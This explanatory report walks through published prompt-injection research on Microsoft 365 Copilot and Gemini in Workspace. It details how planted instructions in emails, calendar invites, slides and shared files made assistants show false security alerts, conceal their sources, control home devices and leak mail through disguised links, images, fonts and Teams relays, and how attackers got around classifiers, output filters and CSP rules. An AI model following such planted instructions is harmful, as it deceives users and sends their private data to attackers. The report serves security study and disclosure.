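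Ahmeti's first test email contained little except an instruction to end the summary with a catchphrase from a film. Copilot detected the instruction and refused to summarise the message. He then placed the instruction at the end of a longer, more ordinary business email. The Outlook button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane was usually more cautious, although it followed the hidden instructions in some email programs. Copilot in Teams followed them most readily, adding the attacker's words to the end of a normal summary.

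Permiso gives no counts, so its results are no more precise than "usually" and "sometimes". The comparison still matters because users think of Copilot as one product. If it refuses to summarise an email in Outlook, the natural next step is to try another window, so the protection in Outlook is worth less if Copilot in Teams will summarise the same email.

Ahmeti next replaced the catchphrase with a security alert. The summary began by describing the email accurately, then ended with a notice that someone had signed in from an unknown device and included a link for securing the account. The sender can use common formatting tricks to hide the planted text in the email, so that the reader sees the warning only in the summary.

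An attacker could write the same false warning in an ordinary email. Ahmeti told a reporter that the striking thing was how much more convincing the text became inside Copilot's own window (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). This is plausible, but Permiso reports no test on users, so the size of the effect is unknown. A citation would help little, because the user asked about one particular email and already knows the summary comes from it. The false warning looks like a notice about the account from Copilot or Microsoft, not like part of the email.

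In one test, the planted instructions did more than add false text. They led Copilot to look up the user's latest Teams messages with a named colleague and put material from them in the attacker's link. If the user clicked, the link could send that material to the attacker's server. Permiso calls this kind of theft realistic but not guaranteed, because it depends on what Copilot can retrieve, how the program displays links, and the company's other protections. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour five days after Ahmeti reported it and completed its fix on 11 March 2026.

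The official severity score reflects the leak much more than the false warning. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) gives the score as 7.1 on CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10. The attack is rated as easy to carry out over the network without an account, though the victim has to take some action. Its effect on confidentiality is rated high, and its effect on integrity, meaning the correctness of information, is rated low. Under the published CVSS formula, the same flaw would score 4.3, in the medium band, if an attacker could put a false security alert into Copilot's summary but could not read any data. CVSS rates effects on the software and its data, and leaves out what a user might do after believing the alert.

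## How was Gemini in Workspace steered?

Researchers steered Google's assistants much as they did Copilot, with planted instructions. The first results, in 2024, were joke poems and a false password alert. By early 2026, other teams had also made Gemini delete a meeting, open an apartment's windows and leak private data.

The results became more serious partly because the later teams tested different products. HiddenLayer worked mainly on the side panel in Gmail, Slides and Drive, which answers in text. A university team then tested the Gemini app and Google Assistant, which can also operate a phone and home appliances. The company Noma attacked Gemini Enterprise, a separate set of assistant tools for searching a company's data. A result for one of these products may not hold for the others.

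### A false alert in Gmail

Earlier in 2024, HiddenLayer steered Gemini through a Google Doc that the model read through an extension. In September, Martin and Yeung tested the Workspace side panels. They first sent themselves an email that told Gemini to greet the reader by a silly title, cluck like a chicken and recite a poem, and not to reveal what the email said. When they asked the side panel about the email, Gemini followed the instructions.

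The planted text began with two of the markers that separate messages in a model's input. Martin and Yeung write that these markers are not essential but often make an injection much stronger, though they report no comparison with and without them. Ye and colleagues' results on writing style may explain why an injection can work without the markers.

The Cancun email had the same structure but a more harmful message. If the user asked about an itinerary in Cancun, Gemini was to begin with the password warning, not reveal the email's contents, and make sure the user had changed the password before it did anything else. A user who asked for a flight time would therefore get the warning instead.

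The researchers altered the punctuation in the web address so that Gmail would not display it as a link, which would have revealed the white text around it. This probably weakened the attack, because the user could not simply click the altered address if Gemini copied it into its answer.

An attacker would also have to know about the trip, or send the email to many people and hope that some of them were going to Cancun. A broader condition would avoid this problem, as in the joke email, where a question about the message itself was enough. Martin and Yeung do not say whether the inbox also held a genuine itinerary that Gemini could have used instead.

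### A poem in place of a summary in Slides

For the test in Slides, the researchers asked Gemini to write a presentation about its own features. They then put instructions for Gemini in the speaker notes of each slide, which the audience does not see. The instructions were to answer any request for a summary with a five-line poem whose lines began with "never", "gonna", "give", "you" and "up", after the 1987 pop song, and to leave the notes out of its list of sources.

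The side panel showed the poem instead of a summary. Gemini in Slides summarises a presentation automatically, so the attacker does not have to guess what the victim will ask, unlike with the Cancun email. Martin and Yeung write that this happens as soon as someone opens the presentation, and that they saw the poem when they opened the side panel, so the victim probably has to open both.

Anyone would notice a poem, so a dishonest author would write a plausible summary instead, perhaps one that omits the penalty clause in a supplier's offer. The author could also put false statements on the slides, but a careful reader could check those. With instructions in the notes, the slides can stay accurate while the summary misleads people who read only that.

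Google classed both results as intended behaviour.

### One file changing the summary of another in Drive

While working on the slides, Martin and Yeung noticed that their planted text occasionally also affected the side panel in Drive. The panel seemed to search all the files in the account, like any retrieval system. To test this, they wrote a rant about bananas as the genuine document and saved a version of the Slides instructions in a separate document with an unrelated name, "Chopin".

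| Files in the account | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The banana rant and "Chopin" | Summarise the banana document | The planted output |
| "Chopin" only, shared from another account | Summarise the banana document | No such document, but a suggestion to summarise "Chopin" |
| A new banana document and the shared file, renamed to mention bananas | Summarise the file | The planted output |

When both files were in one account, a document unrelated to bananas changed the summary of the banana rant. The account may have held very few files, in which case a similarity search that passes the best few matches to the model would include almost any document. In a Drive with thousands of files, "Chopin" would probably rank too low in a search about bananas to reach the model.

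The researchers then shared "Chopin" with an account that had no banana document. Gemini correctly answered that it could find nothing about bananas, but below the answer it suggested that the user ask for a summary of the shared file. Gemini's search could therefore find a file shared by an outsider, although the file had not yet changed the answer. The suggestion alone could help an attacker, since a curious user might accept it. Martin and Yeung do not report trying this.

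In the last test, they both created a banana document and renamed the shared file so that its name referred to bananas. Gemini then returned the planted output. The new name probably caused this, because it matched the request, but the test cannot rule out an effect from the extra document.

Their account is also not entirely clear about which file they asked Gemini to summarise. If it was the renamed one, Gemini returned the attacker's text when asked about the attacker's file, which is a weaker result than in the single-account test, where the planted file took over the summary of a genuine one. A clearer experiment would have kept the genuine document in the second account throughout, shared the planted file under each name in turn, and repeated the same question many times.

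The tests show that a file shared from another account can reach Gemini's search without the recipient copying it anywhere. They also suggest that a file's name, which an attacker can choose freely, can affect whether the file steers the answer. The researchers give no success rates, so how often this works is unknown, and all the accounts appear to have been their own. They say only that the accidental effect that prompted the experiment happened "occasionally".

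### A false warning below a genuine summary

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher submitted to Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays people who report flaws in AI systems. The attacker sends an email with invisible text containing a false security warning and an instruction to add it to the end of any response. The recipient opens the email, sees nothing unusual and clicks "Summarize this email". Gemini summarises the visible text, then adds a warning that the user's Gmail password has been compromised, with a telephone number to call and a reference code.

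This design suits a fraudster better than the Cancun email because it works whatever the email is about, so the same text can go to thousands of people. The user also gets the summary they asked for, which makes the warning after it easier to believe. A phone number avoids the trouble Martin and Yeung had hiding a web address, and the fraud then continues on a call, where neither Gmail nor Gemini can interfere. Eight months later, Permiso got much the same result from Copilot, using a link instead of a phone number.

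Figueroa attributes the success partly to the hidden text being labelled as if an administrator had written it. He writes that Gemini gave this text higher priority. Ye and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, but he doesn't compare the labelled text with an unlabelled version. He also states that the technique works in Docs, Slides and Drive search, without describing a test. HiddenLayer's earlier results make this believable for Slides and Drive at least.

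0DIN rated the social impact as moderate, because an attacker can send the email in bulk but each victim has to ask for a summary. Some victims may not have to ask, since Gmail's mobile app now shows summaries of long threads automatically. Nobody has reported testing the attack on these automatic summaries.

A reporter repeated the experiment, which is unusual for this subject. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that the same method could also put links to active phishing sites in Gemini's response. This makes it less likely that 0DIN's result was a fluke. According to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025), Google said it had seen no evidence of the attack in use and was strengthening its defences.

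### Calendar invitations that waited for a "thank you"

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) described a much larger set of attacks on the Gemini app, on the web and on phones, and on the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. These products read the same Gmail, Calendar and Drive data as the side panel, but they can also start other programs. Most of the attacks began with a meeting invitation whose title contained the instructions.

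The attacks depended on how the assistant divides up its work. One model, the orchestrator, talks to the user, plans the steps and hands each one to a specialised agent, such as one for Calendar or one for Google Home, which controls lights, heating and other devices. Google had built in two barriers. An agent could not start another agent, and it passed only its output to the orchestrator, keeping its working material private.

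The attacker's invitation got past both barriers. When the user asked about the week's meetings, the Calendar agent correctly listed them, including the attacker's title, which put the planted instructions into the orchestrator's conversation with the user. The title imitated the end of the calendar data, so the text that followed looked like a new instruction. It told Gemini to do nothing until the user typed a common word, such as "thanks", and then to use a different agent. The orchestrator started that agent itself after an ordinary message from the user, so the rule against one agent starting another did not apply.

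Some attacks produced only text. Google Assistant read out abuse and a false medical diagnosis, and the mobile app recommended a crowdfunding project with a link to it. In others, Gemini deleted a random event from the user's calendar, or opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights in an apartment. On Android phones, Gemini could open a web page that gave the attacker the user's approximate location and started a download, or open Zoom and send video of the user to the attacker's meeting.

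Gemini also leaked data through the browser in an attack that used two invitations. One made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the day's meetings. The other made it open that address when the user said thanks, which sent the titles of six meetings to a server that recorded them. A similar attack, with instructions in the subject line of an email, leaked the subject line of one other email. Nassi and colleagues list this as a theft of the user's emails and rate it critical, a rating that would fit if the attack had read the full text of a mailbox.

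Nassi, Cohen and Yair count 14 attack scenarios and describe demonstrations of 11. They infer that phishing is possible because an attacker could have replaced the crowdfunding link with one to a false login page. They also say an attacker could use the email leak to build a worm that spreads from one user's contacts to the next. For disinformation through Gemini's long-term memory, they rely on earlier work, which they credit on the study's website to the security researcher Johann Rehberger. An instruction saved in memory continues to affect new conversations, whereas the other instructions last only for the current one.

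It is also unclear whether any of the attacks used a shared document. The abstract lists emails, invitations and shared documents as sources. A table in the paper lists a Google Doc as the source of the abuse and the crowdfunding link, but in the text both come from a calendar title. According to the website, all the attacks worked through an invitation. HiddenLayer's small experiment therefore remains more informative about files in Drive than this large study.

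### What the 73 percent measures

The study's most prominent number is that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. This is a severity rating and doesn't measure how often the attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted a method for assessing security risks in cars. They scored the likelihood of each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors and averaged the scores. Most of the attacks got the following scores.

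| Factor | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop is enough | 3 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate could do it | 2 |
| Opportunity | It can happen at any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The attacker needs the victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | The victim asks a question that people often ask | 2 |

The total is 15 and the average is 2.5, just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". Phishing scored 0 for interaction because the victim must also enter their details, which lowers its average to about 2.2, or "likely". The method then combines the likelihood with the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Opening a window was rated critical, for example, because somebody could photograph the user at home.

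None of the six factors measures how often Gemini follows the planted instructions, so an invitation that worked once in 50 attempts would score the same as one that worked every time. "Very likely" therefore means something closer to "easy to try". The percentage also doesn't quite match the researchers' list, in which 10 of 14 threats, or 71 percent, are high or worse. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, since they demonstrated it with both an invitation and an email, which would give 11 of 15, or 73 percent.

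The ratings assume that the invitation reaches the calendar, which depends on the user's settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues expect that most people never change the default. They also point out that the victim would already know some attackers, such as a spouse or a boss who wants to find out where the victim is. The same is true of attacks through email and shared files.

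The researchers ran everything on their own accounts and recorded videos of the demonstrations. They write that Google's protections were either ineffective or not yet in place at the time.

### Private meetings copied into a new event

The security company Miggo found a way to leak calendar data without opening a browser. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an invitation with instructions in its description field. The instructions took effect when the user asked Gemini a question such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised all the user's meetings for a particular day, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the user a harmless answer.

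The data leaked only if the attacker could see the new event. Miggo says that many companies' calendar configurations let the attacker open it and read the summary. In the findings that The Hacker News quotes, Miggo does not estimate how many.

Nassi and colleagues had already made Gemini add events to a calendar, but they treated this as a nuisance that might send someone to a nonexistent meeting, and they rated its effect on privacy as negligible. Miggo used the same ability to move data out. A filter for suspicious web addresses would find none, because the data left through the calendar. This makes an assistant's abilities hard to judge one at a time. Writing an event is harmless until the same assistant can also read private meetings and share the event with an outsider.

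Google has since addressed the flaw.

### GeminiJack and the company-wide search

In December 2025, Noma published an attack it called GeminiJack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* lists Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search as the affected products. Vertex AI Search is a Google Cloud platform on which companies build their own search services. Neither product is the side panel that a Workspace user sees next to an email, although Gemini Enterprise can search the same Gmail, Calendar and Docs data.

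The attacker plants instructions in a Google Doc, email or calendar invitation and shares it with someone at the company. An employee later runs a routine search, such as a request to see the company's budgets (Security Affairs, *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*). The search retrieves the planted document along with the genuine ones, and Gemini follows the instructions in it.

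The data then leaves through a request for an image, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. A browser automatically requests any image included in a page or an answer. If the image's address points to the attacker's server and contains private text, the request sends that text to the attacker. The employee does not need to click anything and may notice at most a missing image. SC Media reports that the attack could have exposed emails, calendars and documents.

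HiddenLayer's 2024 Drive experiment and Noma's GeminiJack both start from a file that an outsider shares. HiddenLayer's file could change what the user read, but the researchers showed no way for it to send data back. Noma's file could send data out, so the attacker could profit even if the employee ignored the answer. The budgets in the example also suggest that the attacker could gain more, since a tool for searching a company's documents is most useful when employees ask about matters such as budgets.

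Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, the day it found it, and Google had resolved it by November. Security Affairs quotes Noma's claim that the attack set off no traditional security tools. This is plausible, because the leak would look like a browser loading a picture to such a tool. But Noma sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

Google already knew about leaks through images. Rehberger had found one in NotebookLM, a separate Google product that answers questions about documents a user has added. Willison explains in *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration* that instructions in one document could make the chatbot load an image whose address contained private data from the others. Rehberger reported this privately to Google in December 2023 and published it in April 2024, and Google fixed it on 18 April.

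His account, Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, adds that the attacker does not need to control a whole document. A person who can edit only their own entry in a shared spreadsheet, such as a name or a profile description, might be able to reach the rest of the data. He recommended that the product stop displaying images and clickable links that point to arbitrary sites. Fourteen months after the repair in NotebookLM, Noma found an image leak in Gemini Enterprise, so fixing this kind of leak in one product evidently did not fix it in the others.

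### What the victim had to do

The demonstrations differ most in what happened after the victim's ordinary request.

| Product | What the victim did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Side panel in Gmail | Asked about a trip | False password alert |
| Side panel in Slides | Opened the presentation and the panel | Poem in place of the summary |
| Side panel in Drive | Asked for a summary of a file | The planted text |
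| Email summaries in Gmail | Clicked to summarise an email | Genuine summary with a false alert |
| Gemini app and Google Assistant | Asked about meetings or email, then usually typed a word such as "thanks" | Abuse, spam, a deleted event, opened windows, leaked titles |
| Gemini, through a calendar invitation | Asked about the day's meetings | Private meetings copied into an event that the attacker could often read |
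| Gemini Enterprise | Ran a routine search | Company data sent to the attacker |
| NotebookLM | Added a planted document and asked a question | Data from the user's other documents sent to the attacker |

These attacks required the victim to use the assistant, although reports often describe them as needing no action from the victim. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says that GeminiJack required no user interaction, but an employee had to run a search before the attack could work. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that the victim has to ask about meetings or email, but note that people do this several times a day, and settle on "1/2-click" as a compromise. The label matters more to a company deciding whether to buy an assistant than to someone who uses one all day, since employees who never use the assistant were not exposed to any of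 these attacks.

A more useful distinction is whether the victim could still stop the attack after the assistant responded. A user can ignore a false alert, and many employers already train people to be sceptical of them. That training would not have helped against GeminiJack or the calendar leak, because Gemini put the data where the attacker could get it before the user read its harmless-looking answer.

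## How did data leave Copilot through a clicked link?

GeminiJack sent company data out through an image, which a browser loads automatically. Microsoft blocked that route in its Bing chatbot after Johann Rehberger reported it in 2023. So when he tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2024, he tried a link, which sends no data until someone clicks it.

### How a web address carries data

The first part of a web address identifies a server, and the rest identifies what the visitor wants from it. When someone searches a shop's website for a raincoat, the browser usually puts "raincoat" at the end of the address, and the shop's server reads it there. Most servers also log the addresses that browsers request.

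Instructions planted in a shared document or email make the assistant find something private, add it to the end of an address on the attacker's server, and show the address to the user as a link. When the user clicks the link, the browser sends the private text to that server, and the attacker reads it in the server's log. The language model only writes text and never contacts the attacker. Willison writes that researchers have seen this kind of leak in a dozen products.

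Microsoft can't stop these leaks by banning links, because Copilot's citations are links and an assistant for finding documents would be much less useful without them. It could treat links to a customer's own files differently from links to unknown sites, but it would still have to do so in every feature that can produce a link.

### An email copied in invisible characters

Rehberger explained his attack in August 2024 in *Microsoft Copilot*, an article on his blog, Embrace The Red. It starts with an email or a Word file that contains planted instructions. When the user asks Copilot for the document's key points, Copilot instead searches the mailbox for one particular message, adds its text to the end of a link to Rehberger's server, and shows the link with a reminder to click it for details. The added text is in characters that the screen does not display, so the link looks short and harmless.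 When the user clicks, the browser sends the hidden text with the rest of the address, and Rehberger decodes it.

He had expected the planted text to change Copilot's answer. In an earlier demonstration, a Word file had turned Copilot into a fake security service. But he was surprised that the text could also make Copilot search for more emails and documents. Developers call this automatic tool invocation, meaning that the model requests a search and the software runs it without asking the user. Automatic searches let an attacker reach anything the victim could open, rather than only what was already in the conversation, which would often be little more than the attacker's own document.

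The hidden text was written in tag characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Tag characters mirror the ordinary keyboard characters, but each has a number 917,504 higher than its counterpart. Capital A is number 65, for example, and its tag version is number 917,569. Most programs don't display tag characters, but anyone can recover the message by subtracting 917,504 from each number. Rehberger calls the technique ASCII smuggling, after the older standard for the keyboard characters. His planted text included a harmless sentence already encoded this way, as an example for Copilot to imitate.

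Rehberger points out that a user who hovers the mouse over a disguised link can see that something is wrong with the address. Few people do this routinely, and phone users have no mouse to hover with.

His first full demonstration took sales figures. In the second, an email that Copilot was analysing instructed it to look for the confirmation codes that Slack, a workplace chat service, sends by email. Codes suit this attack because automatic messages have much the same wording for every customer, so an outsider can predict what they will look like, whereas a confidential memo could have any subject line. A code also lets the attacker try to get into a system that has nothing to do with Microsoft. However, such codes usually expire quickly, so the victim would have to click soon after one arrived, which isn't necessary when stealing sales figures.

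Copilot composed the address in Rehberger's link, so the link could carry the body of a whole email, whereas Zenity's web-search attack leaked only a yes or no. The instructions could also be written to take effect only when a particular person used Copilot on the document. An attacker could then send the file to a whole department and affect only the department head.

### Seven months from report to publication

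Rehberger's blog gives the dates of his exchange with Microsoft in 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 January | Rehberger reports that Copilot can write hidden tag characters |
| 18 January | Microsoft closes the report as low severity, and Rehberger objects |
| 10 February | He submits a new report with the full attack, using sales data |
| 13 February | Microsoft opens an internal case |
| 14 March | He sends the demonstration with Slack codes |
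| 9 April | Microsoft asks for time until the end of May, and he agrees the next day not to present the attack at a conference that month |
| 16 May | Microsoft is still working on a comprehensive fix |
| 2 July | Rehberger finds that his demonstration no longer works |
| 22 August | Microsoft raises no concerns about publication |
| 24 August | He presents the attack at the HITCON conference |

Rehberger's first report described only one part of the attack, the characters that do not appear on the screen. These do little harm by themselves, which may be why Microsoft closed the report within a day. He answered that the rating would be wrong if the characters were part of an attack chain, and he got no reply until he built and submitted the chain.

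Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* dates the patch to July 2024 and reports that Microsoft did not disclose how it works. Rehberger asked for the details so that other companies could learn from them, but he did not get them. He noticed only that Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links some months earlier. This is consistent with the rule against printing web addresses, which Bargury listed in August. Zenity's slow method of leaking data through citations may be what remained after Microsoft blocked the faster one.

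Rehberger had recommended that Microsoft stop displaying tag characters, stop running searches automatically, and ideally stop displaying links. The first measure would disrupt very little, since hardly anything except a few flag emoji uses these characters, but it only removes the disguise, and the attacker can choose another code. The second would stop the theft of other emails, but it would also interfere with Copilot's main job, searching on the user's behalf. Microsoft did not apply the third to every part of Copilot, and a year later Adam Logue found a link in a diagram.

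### A login button drawn as a diagram

Copilot can draw flowcharts with Mermaid, a tool that turns a written description into a picture. The description can set the colours and shape of each box and attach a link to it. A chart with a single linked blue box can therefore look like a button on a website.

Logue, a security researcher, made an Excel file to exploit this. According to BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025), the first sheet held invented but plausible financial data, with instructions in white text for Copilot to look at the second sheet before summarising anything. White text on the second sheet then changed Copilot's task in stages, directing it to report that the document contained sensitive information and that the user had to sign in to see it.

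Copilot searched the company's mail for the user's recent messages and converted them into hexadecimal, a code that writes each letter as two symbols, so that "A" becomes "41". Mermaid accepts at most 200 characters in a line, so the instructions made Copilot break the code into lines of 30 characters or fewer, each holding up to 15 letters of email. Copilot put the result in the web address the box linked to, labelled the box as a login button and added a padlock.

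Clicking the button sent the emails to Logue's server. A small window showing the server's reply then replaced the button, and Logue made that reply a picture of Microsoft's login screen. After a few seconds the window vanished from the chat. A victim would probably have thought the sign-in had worked or failed, and would have had little left to show a security team.

The pretext is more convincing here than in Rehberger's attack, where Copilot gave only a vague reason to click, which was to see details. Employees sign in to see protected documents all the time, so a login button under a message about sensitive content looks routine. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that Logue's instructions drew on Microsoft's research into "task drift", in which a document leads a model away from the user's request. Microsoft had studied task drift in order to detect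 it.

Logue reported the attack on 15 August 2025, after talking to Microsoft's security staff at the DEF CON conference. Microsoft had trouble reproducing it at first, but confirmed it on 8 September and fixed it by 26 September. The fix removed clickable links from the diagrams that Copilot displays. daily.dev's summary of Logue's post describes the fix slightly more broadly, saying it removed any interaction with dynamic content in the diagrams.

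This repair works however the planted text is worded, which is an advantage over training the model to resist such instructions. A diagram without links sends nothing, no matter who controls Copilot. The repair also took six weeks, compared with more than five months for the one that followed Rehberger's attack. But this repair covers only diagrams, and BeyondMachines doubts that it closes every route. Permiso's attack in early 2026 supports that doubt, because Copilot again put private messages in a clickable link, this time an ordinary one below an email summary.

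### A preview that opened by itself

Rehberger returned to Copilot in the autumn of 2025 and found a data leak that at first required a click and later worked without one. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, his account of a talk in Singapore, describes several flaws that Microsoft has since fixed under the identifier CVE-2026-24299.

Copilot could by then write a small web page and preview it inside the chat. A web page can load material from other servers, so a preview could leak data in the same way as an image. Microsoft had foreseen this and removed ordinary images from the previews. Rehberger then asked Copilot to write a page that loaded something from outside in as many ways as it could, and one of them, a background image set through the page's styling rules, worked.

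A second barrier was the Content Security Policy, which lists the addresses from which a browser may load a page's content. Rehberger found that the policy differed between the places where Copilot runs, such as Word Online, Excel Online and the chat window. It was often permissive, most of all about fonts, which a page could load from any server. With Copilot's help, he switched from images to fonts and got the same leak in many of the applications.

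The remaining obstacle was that Copilot showed the page's code by default, and the browser loaded the font only if the user switched to the preview. So Rehberger asked Copilot, in the planted text, to open the preview itself, and it reliably did.

In Rehberger's demonstration, a colleague shares a malicious Word document. The user opens Copilot beside it and types "hi there". Copilot searches for an email about a code, writes a page whose font address contains the email's text, and opens the preview. The browser then requests the font, which sends the email's text to the attacker. Rehberger showed this in the desktop version of Word, in Word Online and in Excel. He reported the flaw on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft confirmed the fix on 5 March 2026.

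He combined the leak with Copilot's long-term memory, which keeps facts about the user for later conversations. The planted text was in the middle of a biography of Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the biography normally and then asked whether the information had been helpful. If the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved an instruction to put any password or code the user later mentioned into the address of a font. Nassi and colleagues used a similar trick on Gemini, where the instructions took effect when the user said "thanks", but this instruction stayed until somebody cleared Copilot's memory.

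The user's only clue was a notice in small type that Copilot had updated its memory. An administrator would have had even less evidence, since changes to the memory left no entries in the audit log, according to Microsoft's documentation as late as April 2026. Microsoft reported the memory attack as fixed on 6 December 2025. Rehberger thinks the fix is probably further training and filtering, which would be less reliable than removing a function.

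GCVE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) records a severity score of 5.3 and no known exploitation, and STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists an official fix. Both mark the flaw as requiring user action, although in the demonstration that action was typing "hi there". The scoring system has only two values for user action, "none" and "required", so the greeting counts the same as clicking a suspicious link. Changing only this value to "none" would raise the score only to 5.9.

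### How much the click protects

On the Cloud Security Alliance's site, the security company Varonis described two other attacks from 2026, Reprompt and SearchLeak. Both started from a link the victim clicked rather than from a document, and Microsoft has fixed them.

In the attacks that started from a document, the user's click was the last step. Clicking Rehberger's link or Logue's button sent the private emails out in the request for the page, before the page loaded. Checking the page after clicking was therefore too late, whereas someone who follows an ordinary phishing link can usually still close the page without entering a password.

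Like Permiso's false warnings, the link probably also gains credibility from appearing in Copilot's own answer. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) found a related weakness in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots. Links to these chatbots look benign, but the chatbots' built-in login button can send a visitor to any address. In both cases, an attacker chooses where a link or button in a Microsoft-branded interface leads.

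Rehberger and Logue tested their attacks themselves and report no experiment with ordinary users, so the need for a click might stop most attempts or very few. A company can add its own protection, for example by blocking websites that its filter does not recognize, which would stop the browser's request after the click.

How much protection the click provides also depends on the attacker's target. Suppose one user in 20 clicks, a figure chosen only for illustration. An attacker who needs one finance director's emails would fail 19 times out of 20, even if everything else worked. If the planted text reaches 50 employees who decide independently, the chance that nobody clicks is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so the attacker would get at least one person's mail about 92 percent of the time. Requiring a click therefore protects a particular person fairly well but a large company poorly, because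 almost any mailbox there contains something useful.

The need for a click also disappears if a Copilot feature makes the browser contact an outside server unprompted, as Rehberger's preview did. In December, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more methods that needed no click, together called ReLeak. Microsoft has patched those too.

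## How could one email take data from Copilot without a click?

Aim Labs' EchoLeak, which Microsoft registered as CVE-2025-32711, needed no click, unlike Rehberger's link and Logue's button. An outsider sends an employee one email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question that brings up the email, Copilot writes private text into the address of an image, and the employee's browser automatically requests the image, sending the text with the request.

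The attack had to get past a filter on incoming text, a filter on Copilot's answers, and a browser rule about where images may come from. Copilot's practice of citing its sources could also have exposed the attack. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operates internally.

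### The filter on incoming text

Microsoft runs incoming text through an XPIA classifier, a program trained to recognise planted instructions and stop them before they reach the language model. XPIA stands for cross-prompt injection attack, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection.

Aim's email got through because it addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI. Office mail is full of instructions to the reader, such as requests to fill in a form or send figures by Friday, and a filter that stopped them all would make Copilot useless for email. Ravia, who wrote Aim's account, thinks such messages are inherently hard, though not impossible, to detect. He adds that a classifier needs many realistic examples, and good collections are scarce because attacks can be on any subject, in any tone or language.

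The email's wording would have been harmless to a human reader. It was dangerous because a model with access to the company's data also read it, and a filter that examines only the wording can easily miss the attack.

### Why an image needs no click

Copilot's model writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that software turns into formatted text with links and pictures. Copilot removed links to outside sites from the answer before the user saw it, which should have blocked the method Rehberger used in 2024.

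But Copilot's filter recognised only the usual form of Markdown link, in which the address comes straight after the words the reader clicks. Markdown also lets an author put the address elsewhere in the text and refer to it by a label, much like a footnote. Willison gives Microsoft some credit for having the filter and says the company forgot this lesser-known format. Aim's link survived in that format, although the user still had to click it.

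The team then replaced the link with an image. As in GeminiJack, this needed no click because the browser requests images while displaying the page. Copilot also removed outside images from its answers, but its filter again missed those written in the less common notation.

Microsoft could fix this gap much more easily than the one in the classifier, because Markdown has a limited number of ways to write an image, while a request can be phrased in English in endless ways.

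### How a Microsoft service passed the request on

Copilot's Content Security Policy blocked the first version that used an image. A website sends this policy with its pages and the browser enforces it, so it applies regardless of what the model writes or the filter misses. Copilot's policy allowed images from about 30 sources, nearly all Microsoft's. More than a third of the entries covered every address under a domain, including all SharePoint sites and all of Teams.

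The policy controls which servers the browser contacts, but not what those servers do next. Aim's researchers therefore looked for an approved service that would fetch any address given to it, and found one in SharePoint that retrieves material from other sites to include in a page. The policy approved all SharePoint sites, so an attacker could use the service from their own. However, the victim had to sign in and accept an invitation to the attacker's site, which takes more effort than clicking a link.

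A service in Teams could also send the data to the attacker, and it needed no invitation. In the final attack, Copilot's answer contained an image with a Teams address. That address contained the attacker's address, with the private text attached. The policy allowed Teams, so the browser sent the request. The Teams service then requested the attacker's address, and the attacker read the private text in their server's log.

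Willison calls the Teams address an open redirect, meaning a page that sends a visitor's browser on to any site. Ravia describes a server that makes the second request itself. His version fits better, because after a redirect the browser would have contacted the attacker directly and checked the new address against the same policy. His version also means a company's web filter would probably have helped less here than against Logue's button, because the employee's browser would have been contacting Teams, as it does all day.

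In January 2026 Willison wrote about the same weakness in Superhuman, an AI email assistant whose policy allowed images from one of Google's domains. Google Forms runs on that domain and stores whatever a visitor submits, so a planted email could make the assistant send material from dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

Microsoft had a second case in SearchLeak, a Varonis attack that began with a clicked link. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the browser requested an image before Copilot had finished cleaning the answer, and Bing relayed the request past the policy. The list of approved sources that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* (McCann, 2026) dates Microsoft's patch to June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public.

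An attacker can get around a list of approved sources if any service on it will forward requests to other sites. Microsoft runs many services, and the engineers who build one that fetches previews for Teams have little reason to think about Copilot.

### An answer without its source

Copilot's citations could have pointed the employee to the stranger's email. Aim's email asked the recipient not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it, much as it had done for RoyChowdhury and colleagues.

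EchoLeak would have worked even if Copilot had cited the email, because the data had already left by the time the employee could read the answer. But without the citation, an employee who saw nothing odd would not alert anyone, and the email would stay in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again for the next question.

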